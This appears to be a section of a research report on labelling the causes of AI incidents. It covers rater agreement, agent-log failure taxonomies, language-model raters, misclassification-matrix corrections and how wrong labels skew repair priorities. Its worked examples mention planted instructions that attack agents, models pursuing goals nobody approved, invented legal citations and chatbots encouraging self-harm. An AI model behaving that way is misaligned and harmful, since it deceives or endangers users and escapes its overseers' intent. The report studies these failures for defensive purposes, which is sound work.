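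Two of the 20 incidents also show that raters can agree on a class that doesn't identify the cause. In each, a model had invented legal advice or citations. The engineer noticed that the mechanism belonged in the class for model faults, while the consequence, legal liability, belonged in the class for safety and compliance. Both raters chose safety and compliance, from which a developer can learn what harm was done but not what to repair.

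### Failures in agent logs

Logs from AI agents should be easier to classify than news stories, because they record each step. The best-known scheme for them is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Paul and Nandy report that MAST is based on more than 1,600 logs of agents working in teams, that it has 14 failure modes, and that raters agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

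Several of the modes, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, closely resemble Hollnagel's phenotypes, the visible ways an action can go wrong. The high kappa is therefore good evidence that people can agree on what happened in a log, but weaker evidence that they can agree on why it happened.

Labeling the Who&When dataset, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues also published in 2025, is a harder task. For failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, a rater must name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. The best automatic method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Current models probably do better than the 2025 models tested, but the gap between the two figures fits the wider pattern. A rater can pick the agent from a short list but has to search the whole log for the step.

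The answers counted as correct in Who&When came from people who read the logs, so the percentages measure agreement with those people. A developer with access to the system could get stronger evidence by correcting the suspected step and checking whether reruns from that step succeed.

### Language models as raters

No person can read thousands of long logs carefully, so developers increasingly use language models to label them. Cemri and colleagues did this with MAST and found a kappa of 0.77 between the model and human experts. That is lower than the kappa of 0.88 between people, but it could be acceptable for a first pass over a large collection.

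A model's agreement with itself can't replace this comparison, because a model that misreads a category the same way every time will still agree with itself. Suppose a model labels 100 reports twice and gives the same answer on 97, but matches a human rater on only 70. The 97 repeated answers show only that the model is consistent. Two copies of a model are effectively one rater, and models from different developers may also share errors if they learned from similar text.

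A fairer test is to have two people and the model label the same reports, then compare agreement within each of the three pairs. If the people reach a kappa of 0.65 with each other and the model reaches 0.63 and 0.64 with them, the model does about as well as a third person would on those reports. If the model reaches only 0.45, it does worse, even if its explanations sound more convincing. The comparison should also cover each cause separately, since a model could match people on common causes and miss every attack.

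Three precautions apply only when the rater is a model. The test incidents should be newer than the model's training data, which might otherwise include an editor's published labels for them. The tester should shuffle the order of the categories between runs, in case the model tends to pick whichever comes first. A company shouldn't rely on a model to label that model's own failures, because the labels could mislead the company.

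### A test protocol

An AI incident database could test its cause scheme before publishing any totals in the following way.

1. **Draw the sample.** Take some reports at random, then add extra reports for each rare cause. A cause that appears in 2% of reports will turn up only about twice in a random 100. Analyse the two parts separately, because the extra reports change how common each cause is and therefore change kappa.
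2. **Decide how precise the answer must be.** With 100 reports, the kappa of 0.60 for the common cause has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.76. With 400 reports, it narrows to about 0.52 to 0.68. Choose the lowest acceptable result before seeing the data.
3. **Find independent raters.** Use at least three people who did not design the scheme and who resemble its future users. Don't let them see one another's labels or discuss cases until the first set of results is final.
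4. **Start from raw narratives.** Give the raters the original reports and have them write down the causes they find. Afterwards, give all of them the same prepared list of causes to sort. Publish the results of both steps.
5. **Test the labels for doubt.** Include "undetermined" and "not yet examined", and check whether raters agree on when to use them. If everyone marks every report "undetermined", agreement is 100%, but kappa is zero divided by zero and has no value.
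6. **Publish results for each category.** For every cause, show how many reports both raters marked, how many only one marked and how many neither did. List the pairs of categories that raters confused most often.
7. **Revise and repeat.** Rewrite the rules for the worst categories and test them on new reports, with at least some new raters.

The fourth step takes the most work, because someone has to decide whether "the account could delete anything" and "excessive permissions" describe the same cause. Two people should also make these decisions separately, without knowing which rater wrote which description.

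If a category still fails after revision, the database's maintainers can merge it with a neighbour or keep it as a note that doesn't count towards totals. Merging suits categories that lead to the same repair. For example, "unclear request" and "unclear standing instructions" might both lead to better wording. Merging doesn't suit "hidden instruction" and "unclear request", however often raters confuse them, because a hidden instruction calls for a search for an attacker.

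### Why agreement does not show correctness

Raters can agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. Suppose a scheme required raters to enter "model error" whenever a log contains no planted instruction. Careful raters would agree perfectly, but they would all be wrong about every attack in which an outsider had deleted the instruction before anyone saved it.

The raters of the Swedish hospital reports agreed closely on their first labels but changed nearly half of them after reading the manufacturers' investigations.

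O'Connor compared the aviators' answers with those of two experts, who listed 21 codes for the fixed-wing accident. The aviators matched the experts significantly more often than chance on six codes and significantly less often than chance on eight. One of the eight was the code for routine, widespread violations of the rules. The experts included it, but 86% of the aviators left it out, so the aviators agreed well with one another while disagreeing with the experts. The experts could also have been mistaken, since there were only two of them and they settled their list by consensus.

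Disagreement tells us more about correctness than agreement does, because two raters who give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right. In the example of the common cause, the raters disagreed on 20 of the 100 reports, so 20 of their 40 answers on those reports were wrong. On the other 80 reports, both could have been right every time or wrong every time, so anywhere from 10% to 90% of their 200 answers could be correct. To narrow that range, the database needs to include some reports whose cause is already known, such as red-team findings in which the testers planted the instruction themselves.

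## How wrong labels change mitigation priorities

When a database includes reports whose cause is already known, its maintainers can measure how often raters mislabel reports and which causes they confuse. They can record the results in a misclassification matrix, a table that shows what share of the reports with each true cause received each label.

Suppose an AI developer has 200 incident reports. Unknown to its raters, 60 describe attacks, 120 describe set-up faults (unclear instructions or bad configuration), and 20 describe a model pursuing a goal nobody approved. The raters label them as follows:

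| True cause | Labelled attack | Labelled set-up fault | Labelled unapproved goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (60 reports) | 85% (51) | 10% (6) | 5% (3) |
| Set-up fault (120) | 5% (6) | 80% (96) | 15% (18) |
| Unapproved goal (20) | 5% (1) | 35% (7) | 60% (12) |
| **Total with this label** | **58** | **109** | **33** |

These raters do well on the usual measures. They label 159 of the 200 reports correctly (79.5%), and kappa between their labels and the true causes is 0.64. But they label 33 reports as unapproved goals when there are only 20, an overcount of 65%, and only 12 of those 33 labels are correct. Set-up faults are so common that mislabelling 15% of them as unapproved goals adds 18 false cases, more than the 12 real ones the raters found. Teaching the raters to recognise every unapproved goal would raise the count to 41, even further from the true total, unless they also stopped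 mislabelling other reports.

The developer now decides what to repair first. It gives each unapproved goal five times the weight of any other failure because it expects unapproved goals to do more damage.

| Cause | True count | True priority score | Labelled count | Labelled priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up fault | 120 | 120 | 109 | 109 |
| Unapproved goal | 20 | 100 | 33 | 165 |
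| Attack | 60 | 60 | 58 | 58 |

The developer should fix set-up faults first, but based on the labels, unapproved goals rank first by a wide margin. The developer would start retraining its model while customers kept losing files because of vague requests and badly configured accounts.

The order also depends on the weight given to unapproved goals. They come first only if each counts for more than six other failures under the true counts, or more than 3.3 under the labelled counts. People may not agree on a weight that precisely. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated the severity of harm in 10 AI incidents. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.31, even with partial credit for near misses.

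In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) checked more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects by hand and found that 33.8% of the bug reports were really about something else, such as a new feature or a documentation change. Because of these wrong labels, an average of 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug. A team that used those marks to decide which files to test would have wasted much of its time.

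### Working back from labels to causes

Public health researchers face the same problem when they estimate what people die of in countries where autopsies are rare. In a verbal autopsy, interviewers ask the family about the dead person's symptoms, and an algorithm picks a cause. *VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes software that corrects the resulting totals. It uses misclassification rates from a smaller group of child deaths for which experts had established the cause from tissue samples and laboratory tests.

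The correction works because each labelled total is a sum of contributions from the true causes. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the true numbers of attacks, set-up faults and unapproved goals, the developer's matrix gives three equations:

- 58 = 0.85*a* + 0.05*b* + 0.05*c*
- 109 = 0.10*a* + 0.80*b* + 0.35*c*
- 33 = 0.05*a* + 0.15*b* + 0.60*c*

Solving these equations, which statisticians call inverting the matrix, lets the developer recover the true totals without rereading any reports. The three numbers must add up to 200, so the first equation becomes 58 = 0.80*a* + 10, which gives *a* = 60. That leaves 140 reports for *b* and *c*. The third equation then becomes 30 = 0.15 × (140 − *c*) + 0.60*c*, which gives *c* = 20 and therefore *b* = 120.

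The correction doesn't identify which 12 of the 33 reports are real cases of an unapproved goal. It also magnifies chance variation. Raters could easily have given that label to 24 or 42 reports instead of 33, even with the same true causes, and each extra label moves the corrected count by about 2.2. Even if the matrix were known perfectly, the 95% range for the true number of unapproved goals would therefore run from zero to about 40.

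Collecting more reports would narrow that range, but without the correction it would only make the wrong answer look precise. If the developer had 20,000 reports with the same mix of causes, the uncorrected estimate for unapproved goals would be 16.5%, give or take half a percentage point, when the true share is 10%. Pramanik and colleagues give the same warning about large collections of verbal autopsies.

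### When the matrix is wrong

The developer's result depends heavily on one number in the matrix, the share of set-up faults that raters mistake for unapproved goals. The true share is 15%. The next table shows what the correction would give if the developer believed it was something else:

| Assumed share | Corrected set-up faults | Corrected unapproved goals | Resulting order of priority |
|---|---|---|---|
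| 10% | 108 | 32 | Unapproved goals, set-up faults, attacks |
| 15% | 120 | 20 | Set-up faults, unapproved goals, attacks |
| 20% | 135 | 5 | Set-up faults, attacks, unapproved goals |
| 25% | 154 | −14 | None, since a count can't be negative |

An error of five percentage points can therefore move unapproved goals to the top or bottom of the list. If the developer checked 100 confirmed set-up faults and found that raters had mislabelled 15, the 95% confidence interval for the mislabelled share would run from 9% to 23%. To be confident that set-up faults come first, the developer would have to know that this share is above 13.7%. That would take about 3,000 confirmed set-up faults, 15 times the number of reports it wants to correct, even if it already knew every other number exactly.

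Verbal autopsy researchers have far less data than that. *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (2023) reports that 75% of the cells in the misclassification matrix had six or fewer cases, and 32% had none, when the researchers split the confirmed deaths by country.

Pramanik and colleagues fill the gaps with a simple model of the algorithm's errors. The algorithm either identifies the true cause or assigns causes in fixed proportions, favouring some over others regardless of the true one. A matrix for the 19 categories of HFACS, the aviation scheme, would have 342 separate numbers to estimate, and this model reduces them to 37. Where data are plentiful, they can override the model. The approach might suit AI incidents if raters in doubt tend to choose the same label, such as "model error".

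Modelling can't help if raters can't tell two causes apart. If they gave each label to the same share of set-up faults as of unapproved goals, any split of the 140 reports between those two causes would explain the labelled totals equally well. By default, Pramanik and colleagues' software leaves a label uncorrected if the share of cases receiving it varies by less than 10 percentage points from one true cause to another. The software can also avoid impossible results such as −14 by adjusting the matrix towards one with no errors. The resulting number is usable, but it depends partly on assuming that the raters are more accurate than the evidence suggests.

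The error rates in the matrix must also hold for the reports that the developer wants to correct. This is plausible in verbal autopsy, since a disease tends to produce similar symptoms everywhere, but error rates still differ between countries. It is harder to defend for AI failures, because the cases with known causes are mostly red-team findings and fully investigated incidents, which come with good logs. Raters probably make more mistakes with a news story or a screenshot, so a matrix built from the well-documented cases would correct too little.

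Error rates can also change over time. Suppose the developer improves its instructions to raters, and the share of set-up faults mislabelled as unapproved goals falls from 15% to 10%. The same 200 reports would then produce 27 labels for unapproved goals instead of 33. If the developer kept using the old matrix, it would conclude that the true number had dropped from 20 to 7, and might attribute the drop to a repair that had no effect.

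This will soon affect the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to label the reports in the AI Incident Database. After the pilot, the MIT AI Risk Repository announced that it would update the model and prompts and relabel all the reports. Relabelling everything keeps old and new incidents comparable, but a matrix measured for the old model would no longer apply, and the pilot's 10 incidents are far too few to fill a new one. The team plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check the labels as the tracker changes.

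### What to do with "undetermined"

Suppose more cautious raters label the developer's 200 reports again. Every cause they assign is correct, but they mark a report "undetermined" when the evidence is too thin. They do this for 6 attacks, 24 set-up faults and 10 unapproved goals. Those 10 are half of all the unapproved-goal cases, because raters usually need reasoning traces to show what a model was pursuing, and few reports include them.

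The developer now has 54 attacks, 96 set-up faults, 10 unapproved goals and 40 undetermined reports. Its priority scores depend on what it does with the 40:

| Treatment of the undetermined reports | Attack | Set-up fault | Unapproved goal (weight 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 54 | 96 | 50 |
| Spread them in proportion to the other labels | 68 | 120 | 63 |
| Count them all as set-up faults | 54 | 136 | 50 |
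| Count them all as unapproved goals | 54 | 96 | 250 |
| *True scores* | *60* | *120* | *100* |

Although the raters made no mistakes, we don't get the true order of causes by dropping the undetermined reports, spreading them across the causes, or counting them all as set-up faults. Dropping or spreading them assumes that they resemble the rest, which they don't here because some causes are harder to establish than others. Counting them all as set-up faults hides the doubtful cases, as American hospitals do when they record an accident by default.

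The true number of unapproved goals lies between 10 and 50, so their score lies between 50 and 250. Publishing this range is more honest than publishing a single score. A matrix with a fourth column for "undetermined" could narrow the range, but the developer would need to know how often failures from each cause are put in that column.

### Do labels decide what people repair?

Wrong priorities do damage only if people act on them. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, where several researchers have examined what investigators recommend after finding a cause.

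Recommendations are often rated on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Strong recommendations change the system so that safety depends less on what people do, for example by making software block an unauthorised change. Medium ones, such as checklists and revised policies, improve the system but still rely on staff to comply. Weak ones try to change staff behaviour, usually through training or reminders.

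Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, applied this scale to investigations in Victoria, Australia. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, used it for Hong Kong's public hospitals, and Bowditch and colleagues used it for three Australian states.

| Study | Investigations | Strong (system design) | Medium | Weak (staff behaviour) |
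|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 227 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 214 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 300 | 6% | 51% | 43% |

In Victoria, 72% of the investigations produced no strong recommendation. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern over eight years at a large academic medical institution. Of 731 proposed solutions, 20% were training and 15.2% reinforced existing policy, so at least 35% were aimed at staff behaviour. Another 19.6% changed a process. Several types of event kept happening despite repeated investigations.

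These figures fit the idea that blaming staff leads to retraining staff, but most of the studies don't test it. Besides the 47% of contributing factors that concerned people, Bowditch and colleagues found 32 investigations that named only people. They attribute the weaker recommendations to this focus, but they did not examine whether the investigations that blamed people were the ones that made them, and left that comparison to future research.

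The Hong Kong study comes closest to showing the link between the identified cause and the recommended response. Kwok and colleagues noticed that when an investigation identified staff behaviour as a root cause, the panel generally recommended discussing the incident at a meeting, re-educating the people involved or making them more aware of the risk.

The most common root cause in Hong Kong, at 30%, was failure to follow a policy or guideline. Many panels used the term "violation", which implies a deliberate act, for cases where staff had forgotten a check or had not been aware of the situation. Those panels gave no evidence of intent and didn't investigate further. A nurse who forgets a check already knows the rule, so teaching it again is unlikely to help, but redesigning the checking step might.

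Wrong labels can't fully explain weak recommendations. Kwok and colleagues classed 49% of the root causes as system factors, yet only 18% of the recommendations were medium or strong. This is partly because they counted poor training as a system factor, and the obvious response to poor training is more training. They also blame investigators' lack of expertise and the difficulty of making large changes. Even with a correct label, a hospital may choose a training session because it is quick to arrange.

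These studies all judge recommendations by how well they are expected to work. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review, found no study with comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one study it covers, local managers rated 84% of completed actions as having made things better or much better, but they were assessing changes in their own hospitals.

### Responses to AI incidents

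*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,705 entries from three public databases, with one news article representing each entry. A language model extracted the responses that each article reported, then assigned up to five of 32 response categories to each of the 6,893 entries it could classify.

The most common response was to investigate the incident, in about a third of the classified entries. Courts, police or regulators took action in 34% to 45%, depending on the database. Companies restricted or withdrew a system in roughly 20% to 25%, and training or support for the people affected appeared in 11% to 17%.

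Popchanovska and colleagues did not code why each failure happened, so nobody can use their data to check whether "model error" leads to different repairs from "user error". They also do not claim that the responses worked or that companies carried them out, since an announced plan counts as a response. The figures probably understate technical repairs, because lawsuits and fines make news, while a company may retrain its model without telling anyone.

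The records show the responses to a few kinds of failure. Five of them concern lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that AI tools had invented. Courts fined or otherwise penalised the lawyers, and one law firm dismissed the clerk who prepared a filing. None of the records includes a restriction on the AI tool. This resembles the hospitals' focus on individuals, but reporters covering a court case had little reason to ask what the AI company changed.

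Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Accepting the airline's account of the cause would have left nobody responsible for paying the customer or fixing the chatbot.

A developer could test whether labels affect repairs by giving engineering teams the same incident report with randomly assigned cause labels and comparing the repairs they propose. An effect would show up if, for example, a team that reads "user error" suggests a warning message and a team that reads "configuration fault" suggests tighter permissions.

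### Reports are not a fair sample of failures

Even perfect labels would describe only the failures that people report. If people report 30% of attacks, 5% of set-up faults and 10% of unapproved goals, the developer's 60, 120 and 20 reports would represent 200 attacks, 2,400 set-up faults and 200 unapproved goals. Attacks would then make up 30% of the reports but only 7% of the failures. Correcting the labels with a misclassification matrix would not account for the unreported failures, because the matrix adjusts only the counts of reported ones.

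According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database are labeled "intentional"; the share was 51% in an earlier version of the repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. The share of all AI failures that are deliberate may differ, because intentional and unintentional incidents may not be reported at the same rate. If people are twice as likely to report an intentional incident as an unintentional one, a 51% share of reports means a 34% share of incidents. If they are five times as likely, it means 17%. If they are half as likely, because victims are embarrassed, it means 68%.

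Nobody knows the real ratio of intentional to unintentional incidents, but intentional ones seem likely to attract reporters, and Ezell and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both draw their incidents from news articles. A fake video of a celebrity selling investments makes a good story, while a company whose AI agent deletes its files can restore them from a backup and say nothing. In the earlier version of the tracker, 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos.

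The trend is just as hard to interpret. The share of incidents labelled intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Deepfake scams may well have become more common as the tools became cheaper and better, but increased reporting could also raise the share. In the invented example, if the percentage of attacks that get reported doubled from 30% to 60% and nothing else changed, attacks would rise from 30% to 46% of reports.

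Other factors also raise or lower the counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, argues that public attention to AI increases the number of reports, while individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. Editors' workload also affects the counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, surveys 109 entries that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026, and notes that not all of the events happened in those months.

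Comparing harm with use can help. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* for American users who turn to chatbots for support with suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
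| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The number of database entries rose sixfold while the estimated rate of harm fell by nearly half. Someone who looked only at the entries would think that chatbots had become much more dangerous, but looking only at the rate might mean overlooking an extra 1.6 million harmful conversations. The direction of change is more reliable than the numbers because the estimates rest largely on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to other chatbots.

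This method works least well for intentional harm. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attacks mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues found the trends for both cyberattacks and deepfake scams "unclassifiable". The largest group of incidents in the tracker is therefore among the hardest to estimate a rate for.

### Choosing repairs when labels are doubtful

A developer with doubtful labels still has to decide what to repair. It can start by ranking causes with ranges. In the invented example, again with a perfectly known matrix, the corrected priority scores would have these 95% ranges:

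- **Set-up faults:** 99 to 141.
- **Unapproved goals:** 0 to about 200.
- **Attacks:** 51 to 69.

Set-up faults clearly rank above attacks, but unapproved goals could rank anywhere on the list. The developer can quantify this uncertainty with the method Mengesha and colleagues use for trends, in which a computer draws thousands of possible values for each count and records how often each result occurs. In the invented example, unapproved goals would come first in about 37% of draws and last in about 23%. For the chatbot conversations, Mengesha and colleagues put a 59% probability on more use with less harm per conversation, 10% on a worsening trend, and 32% on a trend too unclear to classify.

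The developer should then spend its time on reports that could change the order, starting with the 33 labelled as unapproved goals, since each one carries five times the weight and most of these labels are wrong. If the evidence is good enough to settle every case, a second review would confirm 12, move 18 to set-up faults and move 3 to attacks. The scores would then be 127 for set-up faults, 61 for attacks and 60 for unapproved goals.

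Unapproved goals could still belong at the top only if raters had missed at least 12 of them, most likely among the 109 reports labelled as set-up faults. That group actually contains 7, but the developer would have to reread well over half of it to be reasonably sure that there were too few to change the ranking. Rereading the 58 reports labelled as attacks would achieve little, because 51 of those labels are right and attacks are far from first place. The developer can also stop rereading early if it would make the same repair whatever it found.

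Some repairs help whatever the cause. Suppose the developer is choosing among four measures that cost about the same. The table shows how much of the total priority score each would remove, given an assumed effect:

| Measure | Assumed effect | Using true counts | Using labels | Range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out planted instructions | Prevents 70% of attacks | 42 | 41 | 36–48 |
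| Check configurations and clarify requests | Prevents 60% of set-up faults | 72 | 65 | 59–85 |
| Retrain the model | Prevents 50% of unapproved goals | 50 | 83 | 0–100 |
| Restrict permissions and make deletions reversible | Prevents 40% of each kind | 112 | 133 | 80–144 |

The wrong labels make retraining look better than checking configurations, when retraining is actually worse. Restricting permissions ranks first whether failures are counted by the wrong labels or the correct ones, although its largest effect on any single cause is smaller than that of the other mitigations. It also has the best worst case across causes, so the developer can choose it before anyone has settled the labels.

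This advantage depends on the restrictions preventing 40% of failures. At 25%, they would remove 70 points, slightly less than the configuration checks. The table also doesn't account for restrictions making an agent less useful. Making deletions reversible does nothing against an attacker who copies files without deleting them, so a developer with many reports of stolen data would need the filter as well.
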